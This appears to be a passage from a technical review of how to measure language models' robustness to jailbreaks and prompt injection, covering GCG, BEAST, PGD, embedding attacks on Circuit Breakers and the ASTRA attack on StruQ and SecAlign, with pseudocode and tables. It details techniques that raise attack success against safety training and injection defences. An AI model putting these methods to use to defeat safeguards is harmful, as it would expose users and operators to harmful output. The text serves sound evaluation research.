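Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues found a case in which the choice of judge changed the conclusion. OpenAI researchers had compared their reasoning model o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. According to an automatic judge, o1 withstood about 87.5 percent and Claude 78.9 percent, a difference that would arise by chance about four times in a thousand. Human reviewers put the figures at 92 and 90 percent, a difference well within chance. If the human reviewers were right, the automatic judge's bound for Claude was 11 percentage points too low. In a separate comparison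 over more than five million replies, two widely used judges produced attack success rates that differed by up to 25 percent for particular attacks and 24 percent for particular models.

Two results from Chen and colleagues are hard to interpret because their judge looks only for refusal phrases. One of their defences replaces tokens at random and then has another model repair the text. With this defence, Vicuna refused 82 percent of requests when the attacker had full access, but only 16 percent against a hand-built prompt with five examples, which needs no access. Any attacker who can type a long prompt can use it, so the upper bound on robustness would be 16 percent if the successes are real. However, Vicuna refused 66 percent of requests against the same prompt without any defence, and the judge would have counted irrelevant replies to a garbled request as successes.

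### Certified lower bounds

Failed attacks don't prove that a defence holds, because a better attack may succeed. A certificate is a proof that no input in a given set succeeds. If certificates cover the full feasible set in 20 of 100 cases, the robust rate is at least 20 percent. An attack with an ASR of 50 percent on those 100 cases would then put the robust rate between 20 and 50 percent.

Chen and colleagues derive certificates for detectors that classify randomly altered copies of a prompt. In the simplest version, the defence replaces each token with a mask with probability $\beta$. The prompt's score is the probability that the detector calls such a copy harmful. Let $p$ be the score of a harmful prompt, and suppose the attacker substitutes $d$ of its tokens. With probability $\beta^d$, the masks cover all $d$ positions, and the attacker's changes are then invisible. The scores of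 the original and altered prompts can differ only through the other copies, which have a total probability of $1 - \beta^d$. The altered prompt must therefore score at least

$$p - (1 - \beta^d).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $p = 1$, this guarantees a score of 0.1 after one substitution, 0.01 after two and 0.0001 after four. If $p$ is only 0.9, it guarantees nothing even after one substitution. Chen and colleagues therefore set the detector's alarm threshold at a score of 0.000046, or about one copy in 22,000. For a detector built on GPT-4o, the certificates cover an average of 2.00 substitutions with masks and 2.02 if the defence inserts random tokens instead. In a check on several of their configurations, raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the average to zero.

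These certificates apply only to the detector, not to the whole system's replies, and they don't cover inserted or deleted tokens. Chen and colleagues also warn that a number of substitutions can't be compared directly with a refusal rate, so there is no simple way to measure the gap between their lower and upper bounds.

The upper bounds are weak for these random defences too. With a 20-token suffix and full access, their attack left refusal rates of 62 to 88 percent across three models. They believe the true robust rate is much lower, since a suffix that asks the model to refuse and explain the danger could already make a harmful request look harmless to the detector. The randomness adds noise to the search, which makes successful inputs harder to find but doesn't remove them.

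Other certificates depend on assumptions about attacks. SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because the ASR falls gradually as more characters change instead of dropping to zero. It replaces the assumption with a small remaining probability of success, so its guarantee is probabilistic. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) limits its rigorous bound to small changes around a given input. For jailbreaks and prompt injections, which fall outside that bound, it proposes a statistical relationship fitted to data.

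### Where a tokenisation mismatch enters

If an evaluator optimises a token sequence, then decodes it, sends the text through the application and judges the reply, the bound is valid because every success comes from text that an attacker could type. But the bound is loose, and the defence looks more robust than it is, because the search optimised tokens that the model never received. Chen and colleagues describe sequences with a low loss during optimisation and a much higher loss at inference. In their attack, this mismatch cut the ASR from 88 to 9 percent.

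If the author instead feeds the optimised token IDs straight into the model, some successes may come from inputs that no text produces. The result is then not a valid upper bound on robustness to an attacker who can only type, because it may understate how robust the defence is. The difference can be large. The attacks by Geh and colleagues evade safety training by changing only the tokenisation of the harmful request, which nobody can do by typing. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) applied their method to a small Llama model fine-tuned only on canonical tokenisations. The model's accuracy on a test fell from 94 percent to 6.1 percent, but it would have stayed at 94 percent against an attacker who could submit only the original text.

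An attack success rate (ASR) measured on token IDs is not an upper bound for text attacks either. A weak token search might succeed in 30 percent of cases while a good text attack succeeds in 80 percent. The evaluator can repair such a result without searching again by decoding the stored attacks, submitting them as text and judging the new replies.

A wrong template can make the bound loose or invalid. If researchers use it only during the search and score the resulting text on the real application, the bound is valid but probably loose. If they also score with the wrong template, they have attacked a different system, and the successes don't bound the robustness of the real one. Even one missing whitespace token at the start of the target reply can weaken the search, because GCG then has to push the model away from a token it almost always produces there.

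An over-strict filter discards inputs that the attacker could have typed, such as everything with an accent or an emoji. The bound stays valid because the remaining inputs are feasible, but the search may miss successful attacks. In the test on Llama 3.1, allowing characters outside the basic English set brought no visible benefit, with an ASR of 73 percent compared with 77 percent without them.

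The choice of target can weaken the search in the same way. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues measured how likely several models were to begin their answer to a harmless request for a blog post with "Sure, here". Several models with extra safety training gave this opening an extremely low probability, probably because their training data had contained similar phrases. An attack that targets this opening is less likely to succeed against such a model, even if a different opening would lead to the same harmful answer.

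### The same test scored in different ways

Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests. A token-level attack succeeds on 60 of them when its token IDs go directly into the model. After decoding and re-encoding, 35 of those 60 still succeed. A second attack, which keeps its tokens consistent throughout, succeeds on 50 of the 100 when submitted as text.

| Result | Robust rate against an attacker who can submit token IDs | Robust rate against an attacker who can only type |
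|---|---|---|
| 60 successes on token IDs | at most 40% | no bound |
| 35 successes after re-encoding | at most 65% | at most 65% |
| 50 successes from the consistent attack | at most 50% | at most 50% |

An attacker who can submit token IDs can also submit the canonical ones, so the lower two rows apply to both attackers. For the attacker who submits text, the tightest bound from a single result is 50 percent. Allowing for the size of the test set, the robust rate on similar requests is at most 59 percent with 95 percent confidence. Using only the 35 re-encoded successes, that limit would be 73 percent.

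Combining the two attacks could give a tighter bound. If the first attack's 35 successes include 10 requests that the consistent attack missed, the two attacks together break 60 requests, and the bound for typed attacks is 40 percent. The token IDs seemed to give the same bound, but here every success comes from text that an attacker can type. Checking whether the successes overlap this way requires a list of the requests each attack broke.

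Other strings might still succeed on the 25 requests whose attacks stopped working after re-encoding, so those requests can't be counted as safe. The true robust rate for typed attacks could be 45 percent or 10 percent, and the successes on token IDs don't show which. The 50 percent bound therefore doesn't show that the 40 percent figure was too low.

### Attacks on the embeddings

An embedding-space attack optimises the model's input embedding vectors directly instead of choosing token IDs. The vectors can take any value, so the attacker can follow the gradient in small steps rather than jumping between tokens as GCG does. Only someone who runs the model can submit these vectors as input.

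This is a wider feasible set, since every token sequence corresponds to a sequence of embeddings, but most sequences of vectors correspond to no tokens at all. A wider set gives the attacker more ways to succeed, so for the same system and test cases

$$R_{\text{embeddings}} \le R_{\text{token IDs}} \le R_{\text{text}}.$$

An upper bound on robustness to embedding attacks therefore gives no bound on robustness to text attacks. A lower bound does carry over, because a defence that truly held against embedding attacks would also hold against text attacks.

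Circuit Breakers is a training method that diverts a model's internal representations of harmful content before they lead to harmful output. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) reported a low attack success rate (ASR) for embedding attacks, which seemed to be evidence of strong robustness. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repeated the test on the two published models with a few changes to the attack.

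| Attack | ASR on Mistral 7B | ASR on Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Different optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 replies per request | 100% | 100% |

The original attack was very sensitive to its step size, so Schwinn and Geisler switched to an optimiser that uses only the sign of the gradient. The original attack also started from a row of x's, and the models often produced the target opening and then went on writing x's. They fixed this by starting from a meaningful instruction. They then had the model reply every five steps, and the last row counts a request as broken if any of the 20 replies was harmful.

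Because each request had 20 chances to succeed, judge errors could have inflated the result. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 replies by hand and found one the judge had wrongly counted as harmful, but other replies to that request were real successes. Of 20 replies the judge had labelled harmless, three were harmful.

These results set the upper bound on robustness at zero for the tested requests against anyone who downloads the weights. They also show that the original figures were due in large part to a weak search. Schwinn and Geisler had suspected this from the start, because attacks with unlimited freedom over continuous inputs reach 100 percent success in other fields, and a much lower figure usually means the attack is faulty. They propose using such attacks to check an evaluation. The attacks are less useful for ranking defences, since the same attack also reached 100 percent on Llama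 2, Vicuna and an earlier Mistral model, none of which had circuit breakers.

The test gives no bound for attackers who can only type text into a hosted service, since typing can't produce arbitrary vectors. Schwinn and Geisler call the attack unrealistically strong for models whose weights are private. A bound for these attackers has to come from text attacks. Schwinn and Geisler report that other testers were already getting past Circuit Breakers with handwritten prompts.

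## Keeping an attack to reachable tokens

To keep an attack to reachable tokens, a program can discard candidates at every step if their text re-encodes to different tokens, replace each candidate with its re-encoded form, or search freely and check only the final string. In each case, the program can tokenise and check either the suffix alone or the whole conversation.

### A GCG step with a filter

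GCG programs usually discard failing candidates. In the pseudocode below, `before` and `after` hold the tokens on either side of the suffix, including the request and the template.

```
gradient = derivatives of the loss at every suffix position
candidates = []
repeat 512 times:
    i = a position in the suffix
    v = a random pick from the 256 tokens the gradient ranks best at i
    new = suffix with the token at i replaced by v
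    if passes_check(before, new, after):
        add new to candidates
if candidates is empty:
    stop and report the failure
suffix = the candidate with the lowest loss
```

The attack checks each candidate by decoding and re-encoding it before computing the loss, so discarding one doesn't require running the model. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* reports that *HarmBench*, a widely used collection of harmful requests and attack programs, goes through the suffix positions in turn. A 20-token suffix therefore gets 25 or 26 candidates per position.

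Programs differ in what `passes_check` covers. nanoGCG, an implementation of GCG, decodes and re-encodes only `new`. *AdversariaLLM* reports that the original GCG code and the versions in HarmBench and another toolbox, PandaGuard, do the same. The check in *AdversariaLLM* covers `before`, `new` and `after` together, so it also catches boundary merges.

The wider check encodes more text for each candidate. It also produces one undivided list of tokens, but GCG has to track which tokens belong to the request, the suffix, the template and the reply. *AdversariaLLM* provides a function that encodes the whole conversation at once and then splits the list into its parts, taking merges into account. The toolbox assumes that any defence is built into the model, so an evaluator would have to extend the check for a defence such as SmoothLLM, which changes the text before it reaches the model.

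The paper compared its check with nanoGCG's on 750,000 candidates from 3,000 GCG runs.

| | nanoGCG | AdversariaLLM |
|---|---|---|
| What it re-encodes | the suffix | the whole conversation |
| Candidates rejected | 54.7% | 56.4% |

The wider check removed additional candidates in 94 percent of the runs. The average difference was 1.7 percentage points, but in some cases up to 15 percent of the candidates that had passed the existing filters were unreachable. If the wider check rejects everything that nanoGCG rejects, about one in 27 of the candidates that nanoGCG keeps is a sequence that no text produces.

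The paper doesn't break these figures down by model, although tokenisers differ in how readily they merge across a join. The count probably covers only a small sample of what the searches tried, because it works out at 250 candidates per run, while a run with the original GCG settings evaluates 256,000.

Both filters remove more than half of the candidates. At a rejection rate of 56.4 percent, about 223 of 512 remain. The program could keep drawing until 512 pass, which would take about 1,170 draws per step and add only tokenisation work, but this may not be necessary. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* separately varied how GCG proposes candidates and how it chooses among them. With a better rule for choosing, the ordinary gradient was good enough for proposing candidates. The paper suggests that this may be partly because 512 candidates are more than the search needs.

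A filter can also block the route to a good suffix. With the toy merge table, suppose the current suffix is "ac" (IDs 0, 2) and a much better one is "abb" (IDs 3, 1). Both are canonical, and they differ in both tokens. Changing only the first token gives 3, 2, and changing only the second gives 0, 1, which are the two pairs that fail the round-trip check. The search can still reach "abb" in three steps, through "cc" and "cb", but only if each of these has the lowest loss among the candidates at its step.

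The same paper excludes tokens containing non-ASCII characters from all its attacks. This removes every token that holds part of a multi-byte character, so the filter never has to handle incomplete characters.

### When every candidate fails

The pseudocode stops if no candidate passes the round-trip check. The GCG described in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* discards candidates that fail the check, but if all of them fail, it keeps them all and continues with the one that has the lowest loss. The next step then starts from a suffix whose tokens change when it is decoded and re-encoded.

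When all 512 candidates in a step fail, the likely cause is a fault in the tokens they share. Any two candidates differ in at most two tokens, so their failures aren't independent. If each candidate had an independent 56.4 percent chance of failing, the probability that all 512 fail would be about 1 in $10^{127}$, which is too low for bad luck to be a plausible explanation.

The toy suffix a, b, a, b (IDs 0, 1, 0, 1) fails the check because its text, "abab", encodes to 3, 3. The first two tokens form a faulty pair, and so do the last two. Each candidate changes only one token and can repair only one of these pairs, so every possible candidate fails and drawing another 512 wouldn't help. The exception lets the search continue, but the loss doesn't reward repairing either pair.

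If only one pair is faulty, the search can recover. Some candidates in the next step may replace one of the two tokens with something that passes, and the filter keeps only those. The search can stay stuck only if at least two faulty pairs don't share a token. A run can start with such pairs if the programmer supplies the initial filler as token IDs instead of encoding it from text. For example, a row of separate exclamation marks would fail in many places if the tokeniser has a single token for two of them.

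A check on the whole conversation can fail for every candidate even when the suffix is fine. This happens if the tokeniser adds a start-of-text token whenever it encodes and the decoded template already contains one, because the re-encoded conversation then always has one token too many. A program without the exception would stop at the first step, and the programmer would find the mistake, whereas one with the exception would run to the end with its filter switched off and still report a success rate.

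Without the exception, every suffix that a step returns has passed the check. With it, a step can also return a suffix when nothing passed, and an evaluator can't tell from the ASR whether this happened. Checking the final suffix restores the guarantee, since an earlier exception does no harm if a later step returned a suffix that passes. If the search gets stuck, the program can re-encode the current suffix and continue from the result. In the toy example, a, b, a, b becomes ab, ab, which is canonical but has two tokens instead of four.

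### Re-encoding instead of discarding

A program can apply the same repair to every candidate. It decodes the candidate, encodes the resulting text and replaces the old tokens with the new ones. With an exact tokeniser, one pass is enough, because the new sequence is canonical, so decoding and re-encoding it changes nothing.

Re-encoding can change the suffix's length, as it did in the toy example. Candidates in the same step may then differ in length, which makes them harder to batch, and the gradient in the next step covers a different number of positions. A substitution meant to change one token can also change several, so the gradient's estimate no longer describes the actual edit. The program therefore has to compute each candidate's loss after re-encoding. If it chooses by the candidates' loss before re-encoding and re-encodes only the winner, it may accept a suffix worse than the one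 it replaced.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) on prompts lets each position hold a mixture of tokens, with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, whereas GCG gives each position a single token. Each iteration moves all the weights along the gradient. One projection then makes the weights at each position add up to 1 again, and another pushes them towards a single token.

To turn the mixture into a prompt, PGD picks the token with the largest weight at each position. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* describes a version that then decodes these tokens and encodes the resulting text again. PGD produces one prompt per iteration, whereas GCG has hundreds of candidates, so discarding a prompt whose tokens change when re-encoded would leave PGD nothing to evaluate in that iteration.

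PGD saves the prompt with the best loss after re-encoding, but it still computes the gradient from the mixture, which re-encoding doesn't change. The mixture and the re-encoded prompt can therefore diverge. After 100 iterations without improvement, PGD restarts from a re-encoded prompt, either its own best or a promising one from another attack in the same batch. It also adjusts the strength of the second projection according to the gap between the losses of the mixture and the re-encoded prompt.

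The formula in the paper re-encodes the prompt without the template, so by itself it doesn't rule out merges between prompt and template text. The paper keeps the prompt length fixed in its PGD experiments and doesn't describe what happens when re-encoding returns a different number of tokens.

Its results allow a rough comparison between filtering and re-encoding. Both attacks aimed for the usual agreeing opening on the same 200 HarmBench requests.

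| Model | ASR of GCG, which filters | ASR of PGD, which re-encodes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 56% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 54% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 17% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 57% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 87% |

The attacks differ in much more than their treatment of tokens. PGD optimised 25 tokens before the request and 25 after it for 5,000 iterations, while GCG optimised 20 tokens after it for 500 steps, so the table can't show which method is better. The results do show that an attack can re-encode every prompt it scores and still succeed often.

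### Checking only the final string

The method that needs the least computation leaves the search unchanged and encodes only the final string. Encoding can change the suffix, however, and waste hundreds of optimisation steps. More than half of GCG's candidate substitutions fail even the check on the suffix, so an unfiltered run of 500 steps will seldom end on a canonical suffix. Chen and colleagues measured a loss of this kind, from 88 to 9 percent.

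The search may contribute little even to the successes that remain. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) found that unoptimised suffixes of randomly drawn tokens succeeded on 8.1 percent of 320 HarmBench requests on Llama-2-7B and 5.9 percent on Qwen2.5-3B. An evaluator can lose fewer successes by saving the suffix from every step, checking them all afterwards and submitting the best one that passes. This adds only 500 checks to a standard run, but it can't help if the search left the canonical sequences early and never returned.

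How often a final check fails also depends on where the attack gets its tokens. Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, describe BEAST, an attack that builds a suffix from tokens that the target model itself considers likely. It uses a beam search, which means that it extends several partial suffixes in parallel and keeps only the best. With a beam of 15, each step works as follows:

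1. For each of the 15 partial suffixes, BEAST samples 15 possible next tokens from the model's probabilities.
2. It appends each sampled token to its partial suffix, which gives 225 candidates.
3. It attaches the template's closing tokens to every candidate and computes the loss.
4. It keeps the 15 candidates with the lowest loss and remembers the best one found so far, whatever its length.

BEAST needs no gradient and normally runs for 40 tokens. At one beam size, it broke 98 of 100 requests on Vicuna 7B, taking 2.65 minutes per request on a single graphics card. Sadasivan and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of five replies contained no refusal phrase. Their pseudocode works on token IDs and returns a token sequence, with no check that decoding and re-encoding the sequence gives the same tokens.

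Sampling suffixes from a language model offers some protection against unreachable token sequences, because language models learn from canonically tokenised text and mostly produce canonical sequences. *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) decoded and re-encoded text that a language model had generated, and on average 99.5 percent of the tokens matched. If each token in a 40-token suffix had an independent 99.5 percent chance of matching, 82 percent of suffixes would be unchanged after decoding and re-encoding.

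BEAST's suffixes could change more often than ordinary generated text when they are decoded and re-tokenised, because BEAST keeps the sampled tokens with the lowest loss, and these may be unusual. Sampling also doesn't prevent such changes where the suffix meets the template, since the program adds the template's tokens regardless of their probability under the model.

A check would add little computation to BEAST, because each step appends one token and so creates only one new neighbouring pair inside the suffix. The program could reject the token if that pair fails the test. It should test the join between the suffix and the template only when it records a candidate as the best so far, because a partial suffix that merges with the template may no longer do so after another token is appended. As with any use of the pair test, the final suffix still needs a check with the real tokeniser.

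*AdversariaLLM* also names FLRT (Fluent Student-Teacher Redteaming), an attack that Thompson and Sklar published in 2024. FLRT takes its target replies from a modified version of the model. Like GCG and BEAST, it changes token IDs directly, so it can produce sequences that can't be obtained by tokenising any text. *AdversariaLLM* doesn't describe how FLRT's own code handles this.

### How much of the higher success rate comes from consistency?

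*AdversariaLLM* reports that its tokenisation corrections together raised the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 28 percent over existing implementations, with the same model weights, requests and attack algorithm. This could mean 28 percentage points or a relative increase. From a starting ASR of 30 percent, the first would give 58 percent and the second about 38 percent. The paper shows the effect for GCG against Llama-2-7B on HarmBench, excluding the copyright requests. The evaluation queries the model at every attack step and counts a request as broken from the first success onwards.

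A stricter filter only removes candidates, so this result doesn't show that the filter made the attack stronger. Whether removing candidates should raise or lower the attack success rate depends on how the evaluator scores the attack.

- If the evaluator feeds token IDs directly into the model, the stricter filter takes away successes that come from unreachable suffixes, so the ASR should normally stay the same or fall.
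- If the evaluator submits text, the stricter filter steers the search away from suffixes that would change on the way to the model, so the ASR can rise.

The paper's description of the test doesn't specify which of the two the existing implementations did.

Even with text, the filter seems too small a change to explain most of the gain. If the suffixes that GCG selects resemble the candidates that pass nanoGCG's check, about 4 percent of them would be unreachable. If the stricter filter turned all of these from failures into successes, the ASR would rise by about 4 percentage points. The effect could be larger on Llama-2-7B, because the average includes cases of up to 15 percent and because a faulty join can persist from step to step. GCG might also favour unreachable suffixes if unusual token sequences tend to have a lower loss.

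The other corrections could plausibly do more. One group fixes misplaced whitespace, such as the missing token before the target reply that weakens GCG's search. Another fixes the end-of-turn token, which marks the end of a message. If this token is wrong during the search, GCG optimises the suffix for a conversation the model won't receive.

The paper's introduction attributes the 28 percent to a broader bundle of fixes, covering filtering, chat templates and batched generation. Batching could matter for Llama-2-7B. With the standard library code, its batched replies matched its one-at-a-time replies for only the first 23 tokens on average, compared with 52 with the toolbox's own code. If the two sides of the comparison generated replies differently, some of the gap could come from that difference rather than from the attack.

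An experiment that separates these causes needs at least four versions of the attack:

| Version | Filter | Whitespace, template and end-of-turn fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Existing program | suffix only | no |
| Filter alone | whole conversation | no |
| Other fixes alone | suffix only | yes |
| Everything | whole conversation | yes |

All four versions should use the same code to generate replies, and the evaluator should submit each final suffix to the model twice, once as token IDs and once as text through the correct template. When the suffix is submitted as text, the second version should come close to the fourth if the filter is responsible for the gain, and the third version should come close if the other fixes are responsible.

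The stricter filter also leaves fewer candidates per step, so each version should keep drawing candidates until the same number pass its filter. Otherwise the experiment would mix the effect of consistency with that of a smaller search. The experiment would also need several random seeds, since a difference of 4 percentage points on 200 requests is only eight requests.

The comparison has no unfiltered attack, so the 28 percent does not measure the full effect of enforcing consistency. nanoGCG's check already rejects 54.7 percent of candidates, and comparing it with the stricter check measures only the effect of catching the last 1.7 percentage points. The full effect could be far larger, and measuring it would require a fifth version with no filter.

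Ciosek and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of this kind in 2026, but for a different part of GCG. They replaced the exact gradient with one predicted from the model's internal activations, and left the loss and the way candidates are evaluated and chosen unchanged. On HarmBench, the ASR against Llama-2-7B was 17.2 percent with the exact gradient and 19.4 percent with the predicted one. Against Qwen2.5-3B, it was 49.4 percent with the exact gradient and 50.9 percent with the predicted one. The confidence intervals overlap for both models, so any effect of the prediction was too small to detect.

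The experiments didn't vary the filter. Their settings mention no "additional token filtering", so the program's default round-trip check may or may not have been on. The attack success rate of 50.9 percent means that Qwen2.5-3B's robust rate on these requests is at most 49.1 percent against an attacker who can submit token IDs. The same bound may not hold against an attacker who can only type text, depending on whether the default check was on, whether tokens merge where the suffix meets the surrounding text, and whether the final suffixes were given to the model as text.

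## Token-level attacks designed for a particular defence

Even if every token reaches the model unchanged, an attack can fail because its search doesn't suit the defence. Besides the tokenisation, an evaluator can adapt the loss that the search minimises, the tokens it starts from, the number of steps it takes, and the position and length of the adversarial text.

In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) tested the effect of suffix length and optimisation steps using the deliberately simple rule that a model must never output the word "purple". They fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter models until each avoided the word on all 285 test questions. After they added GCG suffixes to the questions, no model avoided the word more than 3.5 percent of the time.

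Kim and colleagues then trained the models further on prompts that contained ten of these suffixes. The retrained models resisted fresh suffixes every time, but GCG had optimised those suffixes on the earlier models. When GCG searched against the retrained models themselves, the share of questions on which they avoided the word fell to 8.7, 0 and 7.7 percent. On one of the models, each round of training made the search longer:

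| Version of the model | Suffix length | GCG steps |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20 tokens | 100 |
| Fine-tuned to avoid the word | at least 100 tokens | more than 500 |
| Trained on GCG suffixes as well | 300 tokens | 2,300 |

An evaluator who kept to the customary 20 tokens and 500 steps would probably have called the last two versions robust.

GCG hardly worked on Llama-2, the model with the 7.7 percent figure, until Kim and colleagues removed the chat template during the search. The figure therefore bounds the robustness of Llama-2 with its template only if they restored the template for scoring.

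### How StruQ and SecAlign work

StruQ and SecAlign defend against prompt injection. As Pandya and colleagues describe them, both reserve special tokens to separate the user's instruction from the data the model should work on, such as an email. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to ignore any instructions in the data.

StruQ starts from a base model that has not yet learned to follow instructions. According to *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), half of StruQ's training examples are ordinary and the other half have an injected instruction in the data. From the injected examples, the model learns to give the answer that the user asked for.

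SecAlign starts from a model that already follows instructions. It uses direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers to make one more likely and the other less likely. Suppose the user asks for a grammar correction and the data contains an instruction to print "Hacked". StruQ trains the model to return the corrected text. SecAlign does the same and makes the answer "Hacked" less likely.

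Both defences also filter the model's input, deleting the delimiters from untrusted data so that an attacker can't end the data section early and open a false instruction section. Text that only resembles a delimiter gets through. Even so, handwritten attacks, including some that use such text to imitate the prompt's structure, succeed close to 0 percent of the time against either defence.

The filter reduces the set of token sequences the attacker can produce. If $\text{filter}(t)$ is what remains of the attacker's text $t$ after filtering, the model receives $\text{encode}(\text{template}(\text{filter}(t)))$. The attacker therefore cannot produce a sequence with a delimiter inside the data, although such a sequence can pass the round-trip check on the whole conversation.

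Suppose we add a delimiter D to the toy merge table, and a search returns the tokens ab, D and c. The attacker sends the corresponding text, the filter deletes D, and the model receives "abc" as the single token 4 instead of any of the three optimised tokens.

Excluding the delimiter's ID from the candidates prevents this case. A search could still produce the delimiter from several ordinary tokens, and the filter would delete that too. An evaluator therefore has to run the final text through the filter before encoding it.

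### What standard GCG found

According to Pandya and colleagues, GCG originally succeeded in about 60 percent of cases against StruQ and almost never against SecAlign. Chen, Wang and colleagues, whose group developed both defences, later applied them to four newer models using LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights.

The test uses 208 cases from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions, each with accompanying data. The injected instruction tells the model to print "Hacked", and the attack succeeds if the reply begins with that word, so errors in judging success hardly matter. The table gives GCG's attack success rate (ASR).

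| Model | No defence | DefensiveTokens | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7% | 37.5% | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2% | 24.6% | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| Falcon3 7B | 94.2% | 59.4% | 73.1% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.7% | 73.6% | 65.4% | 64.9% |

The 1.9 percent attack success rate against SecAlign on Llama 3 represents four successes, so the robust rate is at most 98.1 percent, a bound that rules out very little. On Falcon3, the bound for the same defence is 18.3 percent. Either SecAlign protects the Llama models far better, or GCG is far worse at finding attacks on them, and these results alone are not enough to tell which.

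The paper's defence, DefensiveTokens, consists of five new vocabulary entries placed before the input. The developer trains only their embeddings, about 20,000 numbers in total, with StruQ's loss. An application can switch the protection off by leaving the tokens out. On Llama 3.1, the absolute values in one of these embeddings add up to 4,332 on average, compared with 34 for an ordinary token, so ordinary words are unlikely to have the same effect.

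Chen, Wang and colleagues call their GCG test adaptive because the attacker knows the new embeddings and computes gradients through them. The attack still uses the standard loss, but its average success rate across the four models was 48.8 percent, so the average robust rate is at most 51.2 percent.

### ASTRA: a different loss

Pandya and colleagues suspected that GCG's usual loss guided the search poorly. To test this, they ran two searches on 50 AlpacaFarm cases, one drawing replacement tokens from those the gradient ranked best and the other drawing them at random. Both searches started from the same tokens, took 500 steps and computed the true loss of 512 candidates per step.

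The gradient made almost no difference. The average gap between the best losses of the two searches was between −0.2 and 0.7, depending on the number of runs averaged per case. Single runs varied far more, with a standard deviation of 8.4, so a lucky start can matter much more than the gradient. If the loss uses natural logarithms, a difference of 8.4 changes the probability of the target reply by a factor of more than 4,000.

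Their own attack, ASTRA, first minimises a loss based on attention. For each token a language model generates, each of its many attention heads distributes a total weight of 1 over the preceding tokens, and the model draws more on tokens with a larger weight. ASTRA searches for adversarial text that moves this weight onto the injected instruction. They expect the model to follow the instruction if it attends to little else.

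For one generated token, write $A_h(j)$ for the weight that head $h$ gives to input token $j$, and $J$ for the positions of the injected instruction. The loss is

$$\sum_h w_h\left(1 - \sum_{j \in J} A_h(j)\right).$$

An attention head that gives 30 percent of its weight to the instruction contributes $0.7\,w_h$ to the loss. The factor $w_h$ measures how strongly small changes in that head's attention affect the probability of the target reply. Pandya and colleagues estimate $w_h$ from gradients on a separate dataset and ignore the 75 percent of heads with the smallest values. For a target of several tokens, they add up the losses for the individual tokens.

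ASTRA first uses GCG's substitution procedure with this loss, then switches to the standard loss. In the attacks that Pandya and colleagues plot, it switches after 350 of 500 steps. The first phase gives ordinary GCG a better starting point. With the same number of model runs, ASTRA took about twice as long as GCG.

They tested both attacks on SecAlign models obtained from its developers. The table covers only SecAlign, with 40 cases in every row. Its last two columns give upper bounds on the robust rate against an attacker who can submit token IDs. The first bound applies to the 40 cases, and the second is a one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit that applies to similar cases with 95 percent confidence.

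| Model and adversarial tokens | GCG | ASTRA | Bound, these cases | Bound, similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 20 after the instruction | 12.5% | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| Llama 3, 5 before and 20 after | 32.5% | 57.5% | 42.5% | 57% |
| Llama 3, 10 before and 20 after | 35% | 60% | 40% | 54% |
| Llama 3, 15 before and 20 after | 45% | 72.5% | 27.5% | 41% |
| Mistral, 20 after the instruction | 32.5% | 75% | 25% | 39% |
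| Mistral, 5 before and 20 after | 57.5% | 77.5% | 22.5% | 36% |
| Mistral, 10 before and 20 after | 60% | 80% | 20% | 33% |
| Mistral, 15 before and 20 after | 70% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 30% |

On Llama 3, adding five tokens raised ASTRA's successes from 8 to 23 out of 40 cases. The extra tokens lengthened the adversarial text and put some of it before the instruction. Without a run that puts all 25 tokens after the instruction, it is unclear how much of the gain came from position.

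Pandya and colleagues argue that a fixed limit of 20 tokens is hard to justify, since models accept very long inputs and a few more tokens in a web page would go unnoticed. They propose that evaluators report how the attack success rate grows with the number of tokens. The robust rate for up to 35 tokens can't exceed the rate for up to 20, because the longer limit allows all the same inputs and more.

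Pandya and colleagues drew 50 cases at random but couldn't run the attack on ten of them because of hardware limits. ASTRA's memory use grows with the square of the input length, so the missing cases are probably the longest. Counting all ten as robust gives a safe upper bound for the full sample. With 35 tokens, the attack broke 29 of the 50 cases on Llama 3 and 33 on Mistral, so robustness on the sample is at most 42 and 34 percent. For similar cases outside the sample, the bounds rise to 55 and 47 percent.

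Pandya and colleagues attacked StruQ first using GCG with 20 tokens, then ran ASTRA on the cases GCG had failed to break. On Llama 3, GCG broke 23 of the 40 cases and ASTRA broke 8 of the other 17. On Mistral, GCG broke 28 of the 40 and ASTRA broke 10 of the other 12. Together the attacks broke 31 cases on Llama 3 and 38 on Mistral, so the robust rate on these cases is at most 22.5 percent for Llama 3 and 5 percent for Mistral.

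GCG succeeded 23 times on Llama 3, a rate of 57.5 percent. Chen, Wang and colleagues measured only 4.8 percent for StruQ on a model also called Llama 3, but they trained it differently. They started from the version of Llama 3 that already follows instructions and used the undefended model's own answers as training targets. A bound for one model trained with StruQ therefore doesn't necessarily hold for another.

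### Checkpoint-GCG: a different starting point

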